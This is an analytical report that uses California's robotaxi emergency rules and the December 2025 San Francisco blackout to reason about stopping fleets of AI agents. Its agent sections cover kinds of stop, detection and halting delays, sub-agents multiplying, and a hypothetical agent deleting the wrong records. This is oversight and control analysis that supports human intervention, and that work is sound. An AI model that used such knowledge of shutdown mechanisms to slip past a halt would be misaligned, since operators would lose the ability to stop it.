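# What robotaxi stop rules teach about shutting down fleets of AI agents

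## How robotaxi fleets and AI agent fleets are run, and what stopping them means

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives on public roads with no human driver. The company that runs the fleet, its operator, can send commands to every car. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or an account. An agent fleet is many agents running at once on shared models and infrastructure under one operator. Both kinds of fleet are many copies of shared software under one company's control, and people outside the company sometimes need them to stop. Police officers, fire crews and regulators have several years of experience in stopping robotaxis, but almost everyone is new to stopping agents.

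Robotaxi service is well past the experimental stage. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 15 markets, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which relays a TechCrunch report of December 2026. Its fleet had about 4,000 cars in October, according to unnamed sources cited in UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027*. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses firmer data from California's regulator to count 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September. Apollo Go, run by the Chinese company Baidu, covered about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter, according to 杨 (2026) in *百度Q3财报*.

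### The car and its operator

The software that drives a robotaxi runs on computers in the car. It uses data from cameras and other sensors to do all the steering, braking and monitoring of the road. The operator decides where the car should go and under what conditions it may drive. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the state's rulebook for driverless vehicles, calls those conditions the "operational design domain". They can include the weather, the time of day and the type of road.

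A robotaxi relies on its operator for maps and software updates. Before Waymo opens service in a new city, people drive its cars around to map the streets, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Waymo has also sent a software update to its entire fleet to change how the cars handle a particular situation, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal. Fleet-wide updates make problems much easier to fix, but a mistake in an update can reach every car.

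### Remote assistants and remote drivers

Sometimes the driving software cannot answer a question confidently and sends it to a person. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site where cones are arranged oddly and the question is which lane they close. The person looks at live camera feeds and a 3D picture of what the car's sensors have detected, then sends back an answer or, in harder cases, a suggested path. The software checks the suggestion against current conditions and can reject it.

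A remote assistant advises a driverless vehicle from elsewhere but does not steer it. A remote driver, also elsewhere, performs some or all of the driving in real time, including braking and steering. The California DMV defines the two separately. The industry's word "teleoperation" often covers both, which obscures the fact that they differ a good deal in what they can do about a stuck car.

In early 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what kind of remote staff they used, and most answered that their staff only advise. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, gives that answer for Aurora's driverless trucks, and the letters from Waymo, Zoox, Nuro and May Mobility agree. Tesla was the exception, writing in its letter that remote staff may take direct control as a last resort, starting from a standstill and at no more than 10 miles per hour, so that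 a badly placed car doesn't have to wait for someone to fetch it. Changing Lanes, a transport newsletter, wrote in February 2026 that Apollo Go and WeRide, another Chinese operator, also have remote staff who can drive the cars, but warned that the details are opaque.

A remote driver can clear a car from the road if the connection is good enough. With a remote assistant, the car moves only if the software accepts a suggestion, and otherwise somebody has to travel to it. (Waymo does have a tool with which trained staff could prompt a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour. By the company's own account, nobody had used it outside training as of February 2026.)

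Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 people are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one person for every 43 cars. They respond to requests from the cars and do not watch them continuously. The median one-way message time is 150 milliseconds between a car and the American centres and 250 milliseconds for the centres abroad, and the average request is answered within seconds. This staffing seems to be plenty on ordinary days, since Waymo also claims in its letter to Markey that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before a person replies.

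Remote staff can fall behind when many cars request help at once. If each request took 20 seconds to answer, a figure chosen only for illustration, 70 people could handle 210 requests a minute. If all 3,000 cars sent a request at the same moment, the last would wait about 14 minutes. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Senator Edward J. Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and takes robotaxis out of service when the load gets too high. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office, criticizes all seven companies for declining to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Without those figures, outsiders cannot check whether any company has enough spare capacity.

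Markey's office, a critic of the industry, reasonably doubts the assurance that the software will refuse bad advice. It notes that federal investigators found a Waymo car made an illegal manoeuvre after a remote assistant gave it wrong information. So a remote assistant has more influence over the car than the word "advice" suggests, and the software may not catch the assistant's mistakes.

### The safe state

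Every driverless vehicle needs a safe state to fall back on when it cannot continue. A safe state is the condition a system should be left in when it stops. Engineers call a vehicle's safe state a minimal risk condition, which the California DMV defines as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not go on. Waymo, Nuro and Aurora all told Markey that their vehicles would pull over or otherwise reach safety by themselves if the link to remote staff failed.

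The definition does not require the car to be out of anyone's way. A car in the middle of a junction with its hazard lights on can be stable and stopped, and its passenger may be quite safe, even if it is blocking an ambulance. California therefore has a separate term, immobilization, for when a driverless vehicle stops in an active traffic lane and cannot move again unless a human retrieves or drives it. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) notes that the state previously learned of such stops only from social media and news reports.

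### Fleets of AI agents

An AI agent has parts that correspond, imperfectly, to most of these. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), describes an agent as a language model with two layers of software around it. The harness runs a loop in which the model produces a plan and a next action, and the harness carries out the action and returns the result to the model. The scaffold gives the model access to particular tools, memory and services. Credentials, meaning passwords and access keys, let the agent act inside real accounts, and so play roughly the role that steering and brakes play in a car.

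The model usually runs on the servers of the company that supplies it, the provider, and the harness sends a request there on each pass through the loop. If the provider refuses those requests, the agent cannot choose its next action. A robotaxi, by contrast, carries its driving software on board and can keep driving without a connection. A firm may run thousands of agents on a model it rents from a provider, and either company can then halt the fleet by its own means. A robotaxi operator such as Waymo normally supplies the driving software and runs the fleet itself.

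The nearest equivalent of a remote assistant is an approval checkpoint, where the harness holds back an action until a person approves it. The rough counterpart of remote driving is a person taking over the account and finishing the job by hand. An equivalent of the safe state is harder to find, because stopping an agent does not by itself leave things in a good condition. An agent that halts halfway through moving a company's files may leave some in the old place and some in the new, with its passwords still valid.

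An agent that starts and directs other agents is called an orchestrator, and the agents it starts are called sub-agents. In talks with industry in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that commercial coding tools already split jobs among several agents working in parallel, but that firms elsewhere rarely connected their agents on purpose. Because agents can start other agents, a morning count of an agent fleet is less likely to still be right in the afternoon than a count of robotaxis, which can't create more cars.

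The two kinds of fleet most clearly share the risk of correlated failure, in which many instances (running copies, each a single car or agent) fail at once from a shared cause, such as common software or a common server. Reid and colleagues argue that one flaw in an agent's specification can repeat across a whole population, and that a workforce of independently minded employees offers no analogue. That seems right about employees, but robotaxi fleets, which have been on public roads for years, do offer one because their cars all run the same driving software.

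Reid and colleagues mention self-driving cars as another system with an agentic loop, but set them aside as narrower than agents built on language models. Preliminary searches found no published work that makes the comparison at length. It has to be assembled from two separate records, one of road incidents and transport regulation, the other of AI companies' incidents and the law that applies to them. The comparison's weak point, which Reid and colleagues identify, is that a car does one job in a physical place, while a general-purpose agent may do almost anything its tools permit.

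### Kinds of stop

"Stop the robotaxis" can mean several different things. A fire crew may want one car out of the way, which can require the car to move. A regulator may want no more driverless trips until the operator has fixed a fault, but would not want the cars to halt wherever they are. It helps to sort stops by how much of the fleet they cover.

| What stops | Robotaxis | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
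| One instance | A police officer has a single car halted | A user ends a single agent's run |
| One area | Cars leave a fire zone and keep out | Agents lose access to one customer's network |
| One function | Cars leave freeways but still serve streets | Agents lose web access but still edit files |
| The whole fleet | All driverless service ends for a time | All agents on a model or service halt |

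In a local stop, someone on the scene orders one instance, or the instances in one place, to stop. For an agent, "the scene" is wherever its actions take effect, so the person there might be the administrator of a computer the agent is working on. A geofencing directive is an emergency official's message to an operator to keep its vehicles out of an area and clear those already inside. California has detailed rules for both.

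An operating restriction is a regulator's order that leaves a fleet's permit in place but limits where, when or in what numbers the fleet may run. In California, such an order can require a smaller fleet, a smaller area, fewer types of road, shorter hours, or a human back on board, according to the California State Assembly. One function is often stopped by such an order, but an operator can also stop it voluntarily. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that in November 2026 Waymo's driverless service was off the freeways in all its markets, under a regulator's order in California and by the company's own decision elsewhere, but was still running on surface streets.

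The broadest stop is a fleet suspension, which halts all of an operator's driverless service or all of its agents, whether ordered or voluntary. It also stops the vehicles or agents that were working properly. Stops for agents have the same four scopes, but they can happen at several technical layers, from a single process up to the provider's servers.

### Where the time goes

No stop is immediate, because three delays come first. The detection delay lasts from the start of a fault until someone notices it, the decision delay from then until someone orders a stop, and the halting delay from the order until the stop takes effect. Each delay needs a different remedy. Faster communications, for example, will do little for a company whose staff spend an hour deciding whether to halt.

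In a hypothetical case, a robotaxi is heading for a flooded underpass. A resident reports the water after three minutes, an emergency official takes five more to send a geofencing directive, and the operator takes another two to pass it on and turn the car round. The whole process takes ten minutes, but the signal reaches the car in a fraction of a second.

In a hypothetical case, an agent begins deleting the wrong records from a database, one every second. An alarm goes off after four minutes, the engineer on call reads it and orders a halt six minutes later, and the agent's password stops working a minute after that. By then the agent has deleted 660 records. If it had started ten sub-agents that each worked at the same speed, and their passwords had stopped working when its own did, they would have deleted up to 6,600 more.

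If *n* instances each take *r* harmful actions a minute, the harm done before the stop is about *n* × *r* × (detection + decision + halting delay, in minutes). A correlated failure raises *n*. It can also lengthen the delays, because the same few people have more instances to handle. Agents can have a very high *r* as well. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can cascade through a system of agents faster than a human can intervene, so they would rely more on automatic guardrails.

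### Four questions for the cases

The same four questions apply to each case, whether it concerns cars or agents:

1. Can someone stop one instance, or only the whole fleet? If the only control is a fleet suspension, officials may hesitate to use it over a minor fault.
2. Do the instances fail together? A procedure that works well for one stuck car may be useless for a hundred.
3. How long does human intervention take, and which of the three delays accounts for most of it?
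4. How far does the authority to stop the fleet depend on the operator's cooperation? Under California DMV's definitions an emergency official identifies the area to avoid, and the company then directs its cars to leave it. The official has the legal power, but the working control stays with the company.

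## California's rules for stopping or clearing individual robotaxis

California firefighters who find a robotaxi in the way rely on Assembly Bill 1777, which the legislature passed in 2024, and on regulations from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless fleets. The regulations, adopted on 28 April 2026, put the law into practice and add to it. The emergency provisions came into force on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* (2026).

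San Francisco officials had been complaining for years. In January 2023 the city's County Transportation Authority wrote to the state's utilities regulator about 911 calls over driverless cars blocking traffic. According to the letter, which the California State Assembly quotes, the stops seemed to last from minutes to hours. The authority suspected the calls covered only a fraction of the stops, since most stops happened late at night, when few people were on the street to notice.

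The rules are spread over three texts. Section 38751 of the Vehicle Code, which FindLaw reproduces, is the part of Assembly Bill 1777 that deals with emergencies. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* covers test vehicles and holds most of the definitions, and its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* covers vehicles in regular service. All three place their duties on the "manufacturer", which for a company like Waymo means the operator. The statute binds operators directly, while Article 3.8 requires them to certify their emergency arrangements when they apply for a permit or for changes to one.

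### Reaching a person who can act

When a driverless car blocks a fire engine, a firefighter can call a dedicated emergency line, which the operator must staff whenever its cars are on public roads, or speak through a two-way voice device on the car. A remote worker must answer either one within 30 seconds. The legislature had already chosen that limit when a call to Waymo spent 53 minutes on hold during a San Francisco blackout in December 2025, according to the California State Assembly.

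The person who answers the phone must also know what is happening on the road. The statute requires awareness of "all autonomous vehicles on public roads", while the California DMV's regulation requires it only for "the autonomous vehicle". The difference matters little when one car is stuck, but when twenty are stuck, a worker who can see only one of them may send it down a street that the other nineteen are blocking.

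The two texts also differ on whether the person who answers must be able to control the car. The statute requires that person to have this ability, in the ways described below. The regulation requires only that the operator have remote staff who can do so, and the DMV's definition of remote operations support includes customer service and dispatching. An operator that followed only the regulation might have someone answer in ten seconds and then transfer the call. A regulation can't normally relax a statute, so the statute's stricter wording should prevail if the difference is challenged in court.

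The 30-second limit applies only to answering the call, and neither text limits how long the car may then take to move. An operator could answer every call immediately, leave a car blocking the street for an hour and still meet the limit.

### What the remote worker can do

The statute requires the remote worker to be able to immobilize the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. Because the list uses "or", an operator that could only immobilize its cars might claim to comply. The DMV's rules for remote assistants, which Article 3.8 extends to regular service, require more. An assistant must be able to follow first responders' instructions, bring the car to a controlled stop "in its current travel path", and keep it there. During a traffic stop or inspection, the assistant must obey the officer and may not move the car until the officer says so.

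The rules therefore do more to ensure that a car can be stopped than that it can be moved. That suits a police officer who wants a car to stay put, but not a firefighter, because a car stopped in its travel path blocks the fire engine. Even when the law requires an operator to be able to move the car, the driving software may still reject a remote assistant's suggestion. An operator with remote drivers is better able to move it.

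A remote employee carries out the firefighter's order, and that employee does not have to be in the United States. The DMV told the Assembly's committee that it accepts foreign driving licences for remote staff.

### The manual override

An override system lets someone physically present take control of the car and hold it still or drive it away. California's 2026 rules give officials the right to use an override system if the car has one, but these clauses don't require the operator to fit one. The statute covers vehicles "equipped with an override system", and the clause in Article 3.8 begins with "If". The California DMV's press release, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), can give the impression that every robotaxi must have one, because it lists "access to manual vehicle override systems" among the requirements.

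Section 38750, an older part of the Vehicle Code, probably does not make any kind of override compulsory. Both newer texts treat the override as something a car may lack, and Article 3.8 provides for vehicles with no steering wheel or pedals. Someone could argue otherwise, because the statute ties the override to section 38750 and every permit applicant must certify that its vehicles meet that section's equipment requirements.

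If a robotaxi has an override, the operator must give police officers and firefighters access to it and train them to use it. The statute does not name ambulance crews, although the DMV counts emergency medical staff as first responders. A paramedic stuck behind a robotaxi can phone the operator but has no stated right to get in and drive it away.

The override is the only power in these rules that lets an official control the car directly. The police news site Officer.com, which published *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, also carried footage of a Nashville officer moving a Waymo car that was blocking traffic. California requires the operator to publish a First Responder Interaction Plan, which explains how to tell whether a car is driving itself, how to cut its electrical power, and how to drive, tow or otherwise remove it from the road.

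### Clearing an area, and the two minutes

At a large fire, the crew can use a geofencing directive to order every robotaxi out of several streets. Dispatchers, police officers and first responders can send one, and the statute's list of eligible officials is open-ended. The sender can use any common means of communication and identify the area by street address, intersection or coordinates. The directive must state how long the area will stay closed, based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency, and an official can extend the closure.

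Accounts of the next step differ on what has to happen within two minutes. CalMatters' *AB 1777* (2024), a page that tracks the bill, includes an AI-written summary that says operators "must obey within two minutes", which a reader would take to mean that the cars must be out by then. In the DMV's press release, operators direct their fleets "to leave the identified areas within two minutes", which could mean either that the cars must be out by then or that the operators must have given the instruction by then.

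Both the statute and Article 3.8 give the operator two minutes to send the order, and neither sets a deadline for the cars to be gone. Under the statute, "within two minutes of receiving an emergency geofencing message", the operator "shall issue direction to its fleet to leave or avoid the area", so the time limit applies to issuing the direction. Article 3.8 puts the time limit after the words about leaving the area, which may explain some of the confusion, but the operator's duty is still to "issue direction".

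An early version of the bill, preserved by CalMatters, would have required manufacturers to certify that the vehicle itself could respond to and comply with geofencing protocols. The final version instead places the duty on the company and requires it to provide a message.

A robotaxi travelling at 25 miles per hour covers about 0.8 miles in two minutes, so one that is half a mile from a fire could enter the closed area after the official has sent the directive, without the operator missing a deadline. A car already inside might receive its order promptly but be unable to leave because traffic has boxed it in. There is still a reasonable case for the legislature's choice, because an operator controls how fast it sends a message but not how fast the street clears, and a fixed exit time could reward operators for rushing cars through an emergency scene.

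The DMV's press release goes further than the regulation. It says that any car already inside the zone "must exit" and that violations may lead to permit restrictions or suspension, depending on the circumstances. The department may restrict or suspend a permit when it finds an unreasonable risk, so it can act against an operator whose cars stay in the zone. But it would have to show that the cars were dangerous, because the regulation sets no deadline for leaving.

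The channel also takes time to set up. After an agency notifies the operator that it wants to send directives, the operator has 30 business days to supply the information the agency needs. If a fire department gave notice on 1 July 2026, the operator could legally have taken until mid-August to provide it.

### Who performs each stop

| Power | Who may use it | Who stops or moves the car | Time limit |
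|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency line or voice link | Emergency officials | The operator's remote staff, on request | 30 seconds to answer |
| Manual override, where fitted | Police and firefighters | The official | None |
| Geofencing directive | Emergency officials | The operator sends the order and the cars' software carries it out | Two minutes to send the order |
| Towing | First responders | A tow crew, in coordination with remote staff | None |
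| Notice of noncompliance | Police | Nobody, since the notice stops no car | 72 or 24 hours to forward it to the DMV |

An official can move a car out of the way without the operator's active help only by using the override or a tow truck, and both work on one car at a time. The geofencing directive can reach the whole fleet, but it goes through the operator's systems. If those systems went down, the emergency line, the voice link and the directive could all fail together, probably when many cars needed attention. Officials would then have to go from car to car.

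The 30-second limit shortens the time before the operator learns what the official wants, and the two-minute limit caps the time the operator takes to pass on an order. The rest of the halting delay, from the operator's message until the street is clear, has no limit.

### Checking that an order is genuine

Someone who can pass for an official could exploit a rule that makes operators obey officials quickly. The emergency number is public because the operator must include it in the First Responder Interaction Plan and publish the plan. Officials can send geofencing directives by ordinary means of communication. Neither section 38751 nor Article 3.8 specifies how the operator should confirm that the sender is really an official.

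Two provisions come close to requiring operators to verify the source of a request. The 30-business-day set-up period gives operators time to issue passwords, agree on call-back numbers or build a secure website, but the rules leave that choice to them. Article 3.8 also requires operators to certify that their vehicles meet industry standards for defending against cyber-attacks and "false vehicle control commands". That should help against a forged signal to the car, but it does little against a caller who persuades a remote worker to stop one, because the worker's command is genuine.

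The harm a false order could do depends on which power it abuses. Someone who tricked an operator into stopping a car could leave a passenger alone in it with a stranger outside. Someone who gained access to the override could drive the car away. A false geofencing directive would do less harm to each passenger but affect far more of them, because it could close a neighbourhood to an operator's whole fleet for as long as the sender specified.

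Strict identity checks on callers might not achieve much when the request concerns a single car. According to the California State Assembly, activists disabled driverless cars in 2023 by placing traffic cones on their hoods, which required no credentials. Remote staff may also be able to check through the car's cameras whether a fire engine is there. A directive for a whole district is harder to verify by camera and can do more damage, so it seems to deserve stronger proof of identity.

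Verifying a directive also takes time. Two minutes is not long to investigate an unfamiliar sender, and an operator that refuses a real directive may put a car in the path of a fire crew. If wrongly refusing would do much more harm than wrongly obeying, the operator should obey first and check afterwards. It is better to verify agencies during set-up, before any emergency, so that the operator can act on a message over the agreed channel without further checks. The California rules permit this but do not require it. They also set no penalty for a false directive, although the general law against impersonating an officer presumably applies.

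### Notices of noncompliance

A police officer who sees a robotaxi run a red light has no driver to ticket, so Assembly Bill 1777 created the notice of noncompliance. The notice is weaker than a ticket, although Zhou (2026), in *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, reported that driverless vehicles "could be ticketed for moving violations". An earlier version of the bill would have had police cite the manufacturer outright. Under the law as passed (FindLaw, *California Code, Vehicle Code*), a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the operator can contest it.

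The officer leaves the notice with the car's registration and insurance papers, or gives it to a company representative who comes to the scene. The operator has 72 hours after receiving the notice to forward it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer has marked it for priority review because the driving looked dangerous. When the notice is left in an empty car, it isn't obvious when the operator has received it. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to the industry, suggests a partial remedy, which is that the officer may tell the remote worker that a notice is coming.

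The Assembly's paper raised the concern that police need not send the DMV a copy of the notice, which would leave the department dependent on the company that had broken the rule. That criticism is fair for traffic stops. But when an officer writes a notice without stopping the car, the DMV requires the officer to send copies to both the department and the operator within 72 hours.

The paper also pointed out that a notice has no specified penalty and that it was unclear what the DMV would do with one. Article 3.8 partly clarifies this. The DMV can follow up a notice by demanding information from the operator, including video and sensor data, and an operator that does not respond risks its permit. According to the memo, an operator that fails to forward a notice on time can also have its permit restricted, suspended or revoked. The operator therefore faces a stated consequence for not forwarding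 a notice on time, but none for the traffic violation itself unless the DMV concludes that the fleet's driving poses an unreasonable risk.

The Assembly's paper gives 1 January 2026 as the start date for the notices, but Article 3.8, the DMV's memo and Officer.com all give 1 July. July must be right, because the statute did not allow the power to begin until the DMV had issued regulations on it, and the DMV adopted them only at the end of April.

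### Counting the cars that get stuck

The new rules also require operators to report immobilizations. An immobilization is a stop in a traffic lane that ends only when a human retrieves or drives the car. The reports are quarterly and the requirement took effect on 28 April 2026, according to California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), so the first full quarter ran from July to September.

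Each report covers how many minutes the car was stopped, what the operator tried before a human took over, and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, interfered with an emergency scene or stopped on rail tracks. The operator must also report whether several of its cars became immobilized at the same time. This requirement matters most for fleets because it will give the DMV a regular record of correlated failures. Operators of commercial fleets also report the time, place and vehicle number of each stop, so the DMV should be able to work out how many cars were involved.

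Under the legal definition, a car that blocks a lane for 40 minutes and then drives off after a remote assistant's suggestion has not been immobilized, so the operator doesn't have to report it. The count will therefore miss some of the stops that annoy fire crews most. The number of minutes is also a single total, which doesn't show how much time was spent noticing the problem, trying to free the car remotely, or waiting for someone to arrive.

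Article 3.8 requires no routine report on how quickly operators answer the emergency line or act on geofencing directives. The DMV can request records of emergency response interactions when it looks into an incident, but outsiders have no regular figures to check whether operators meet the 30-second and two-minute limits.

### The Presidio on 4 July 2026

On 4 July 2026, three days after the emergency provisions took effect, gridlock stranded robotaxis in the Presidio, a large park in San Francisco. Batteries ran flat, and tow trucks had to remove vehicles. It is unclear whether any official sent a geofencing directive, so the episode doesn't show that the rule on those directives failed.

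Officials might not have sent one for two reasons. First, the agencies may not yet have had a working channel. If the request for one came on or after 1 July, operators were still within the 30 business days that the law allows for setting it up. Second, the congestion was probably not an emergency under the statute, which defines one as a "sudden, unexpected occurrence" that demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential services. Heavy traffic is expected on Independence Day, although a blocked ambulance route could have made it an emergency.

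An early directive might have kept more robotaxis from entering the area. Once the roads had jammed, it could have achieved much less, because even if the operator had sent the order within seconds, the cars would have had nowhere to go. The emergency line has the same limit, and so does the override, since a firefighter at the wheel can't drive through stationary traffic either. A car with a flat battery has to be towed, because neither a remote worker nor an official on the scene can drive it away.

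The operator's immobilization report for July to September should list cars that needed towing from a traffic lane, how long they were stopped, and whether they were stuck together. The Assembly's list of fields does not include whether an official had sent a directive, so the DMV would have to ask the operator for that separately.

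## The December 2025 blackout in San Francisco

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic signals went dark, Waymo's robotaxis stopped at or in the middle of intersections, and by early evening the company had suspended its service. Waymo explained that the cars had sent requests to its remote assistants faster than the assistants could answer, and some had waited in the street for a reply.

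### From noon to night

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes it also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car stays stopped until it gets an answer. Waymo (2026) described this in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services in the state, and included a timeline of the day. Some signals were already dark at noon, but the company says its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours.

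The city's records show trouble somewhat earlier. Firefighters reached the substation at 2:20 p.m. and had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic so that more crews could get in, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing on behalf of the city's transport, police, fire and emergency departments. Dispatchers began calling Waymo's emergency hotline at about 3 p.m. Around the same time, Waymo started to bring some cars back to its depot, but only because its own buildings had lost power. An hour later, its press office told the San Francisco Chronicle that the cars were still serving the city, according to the newspaper's report in Mass Transit, *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

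The requests surged at about 5 p.m. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, later told the city's supervisors that the cars were encountering more and more dark signals as the outage continued into the evening, The Voice of San Francisco reported. The utility had also estimated that power would return sooner than it did.

The blockages began to delay emergency crews. An ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. met a stalled Waymo car. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would come, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:32 the city sent firefighters to a burning building near Grant Avenue and messaged robotaxi companies to avoid the area. By 5:43 another Waymo car was fully blocking Grant Avenue, and a dispatcher who called then to have it removed was still on hold ten minutes later.

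At 5:46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, about the blocked fire engine, and at about 5:55 Waymo suspended its service. He also phoned her and, by his account, asked her to get the cars off the road immediately. The texts don't show when he called, so it is hard to tell whether he prompted the suspension. At 8:24 Mawakana wrote that her teams had cleared the locations before 7 and that she was sorry nobody had told him.

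Service resumed on Sunday, except where the power was still out. Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that most customers had electricity again by midday.

The decision delay was therefore about 55 minutes measured from the surge in requests, or nearly three hours measured from the dispatchers' first calls. Halting the fleet took longer. The city received most of its reports of stuck cars between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, told the supervisors that the company had not cancelled trips immediately because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations. Some cars were still driving back to base at 8:24 p.m.

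The hotline had failed before. According to SFMTA, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo during another emergency on 8 June 2025 without getting an effective response, and the company acted only after the mayor sent a text. Direct contact between a mayor and an executive is useful, but few cities could count on having it.

### What the numbers count

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo has not disclosed how many of those crossings involved a remote assistant, but the figure suggests that the software usually handled dark junctions and that most of the trouble came from cars waiting.

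Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of about two per car. The utilities regulator counts such a stop when the car cannot proceed without outside help. Several accounts give the number of stops as the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), for example, describes more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, nearly twice the number in the area.

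Waymo warns that the total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers' erratic behaviour, and that more than 96% ended with the car driving itself away. The caveat is fair, but Waymo has not released how long the stops lasted, and the total counts a 40-minute stop the same as a two-minute one. If every stop lasted only the two-minute minimum, the cars were stopped for about 53 hours in all. The true figure could be several times higher.

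Waymo knows of 62 cars that its roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved and two that first responders moved. The city documented at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars, and it thinks the real number is higher because crews had more urgent work than keeping records. Either way, about 1,530 of the 1,593 stops would not count as immobilizations, so the DMV's new reports would omit them if the blackout happened again today.

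The city counted 42 separate incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one vehicle. In seven, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

City dispatchers spent two hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The others averaged just under three and a half minutes, about seven times the 30 seconds that California now allows for answering. The dispatchers were also handling about 40% more 911 calls than on an average day, most of them unrelated to robotaxis.

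On 9 January 2026, Waymo claimed that its data on the stops were confidential. It released the main figures three weeks later but reserved the right to withhold such data in future.

### Why the assistants fell behind

A team of assistants with plenty of time to spare on an ordinary day can be far too small in a blackout. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, 10 assistants who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 20 requests a minute.

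On an ordinary day, each car requests help once every two hours. The fleet sends about eight requests a minute, which keep about four assistants busy. The other six are free, so someone can usually answer a new request at once.

Then the power fails, and each car reaches a dark signal and sends a request to the assistants every five minutes of driving. If the cars never had to wait, they would send close to 200 requests a minute, nearly ten times as many as the assistants can handle. A queue forms almost immediately. It stops growing only because a car waiting for an answer can't drive on to the next dark signal and send another request.

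The queue settles when as many cars leave it as join it. The assistants release 20 cars a minute and each drives for five minutes, so 100 cars are moving at any time and 900 are standing still. At 20 answers a minute, a car that joins a queue of 900 waits about 45 minutes. The general rule, once a queue has formed, is:

wait ≈ (number of cars ÷ answers per minute) − minutes of driving between requests

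The same rule shows what different remedies would do.

| Case | Wait | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|
| Blackout, 10 assistants | 45 minutes | 900 of 1,000 |
| Twice as many assistants | 20 minutes | 800 of 1,000 |
| Half as many cars | 20 minutes | 400 of 500 |
| A request only every 25 minutes of driving | 25 minutes | 500 of 1,000 |

Doubling the staff cuts the wait by more than half but leaves 800 cars in the street, because a car that gets a quick answer soon reaches another dark signal. The operator would need about 90 assistants to eliminate the queue by hiring alone. Reducing how often cars request help gets more of them moving with the same staff. If each car requested help only about once every 50 minutes, no lasting queue would form.

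Although more than half the assistants are idle on the ordinary day, a 2.4-fold rise in requests is enough to reach that threshold and make the whole team busy. Typical waiting times would give a manager very little warning, because waits stay short until the spare capacity is nearly gone.

Suspending service doesn't empty the queue either. Even if every waiting car drove straight to its depot after getting an answer and made no further requests, the last of the 900 would set off 45 minutes after the order. This may partly explain why San Francisco's reports peaked after 5:55 p.m., although people also take time to report a blocked street.

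Unlike in the example, the 829 cars were not all in the area at once, and Waymo's assistants were also serving other cities. Some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, as Bryant Walker Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. An assistant who answers requests in order of arrival might clear a car to go while the car in front of it is still waiting, which wastes the answer. Smith suspects that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning requests are inadequate, and that poor sorting can cause far longer delays than a staff shortage alone. He was speculating about Waymo, but the company later told supervisors that it had introduced a form of triage, according to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

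A shared server failure can also stop many cars at once, but in San Francisco the cars stopped because they all followed the same cautious rule and relied on one pool of people to answer their requests. Testing a single car at a single dark signal would not have revealed the problem, because that car would have got its answer in seconds.

### The staff behind the cars

In a letter to the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey on 17 February 2026, Waymo said its roughly 70 assistants on duty were in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. About half are in the United States, including the whole Event Response Team, the senior staff who deal with collisions, police and towing.

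Responses take seconds on average, including the assistant's thinking time, but that average comes mostly from ordinary days and is a poor guide to response times in the worst hour of the year. Markey had also asked how often the cars request help. Waymo replied that the raw number was not material to understanding how well its system performs. The number may indeed be a poor measure of driving skill, since some requests are only for a person to check whether the cabin is clean. But the peak rate of requests matters most for judging whether 70 people are enough.

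Waymo says its software resolves most requests by itself, which is compatible with cars having sat waiting for an answer during the blackout. On an ordinary day most requests probably need no answer, but the blackout produced a great many that keep a car stopped until it gets one.

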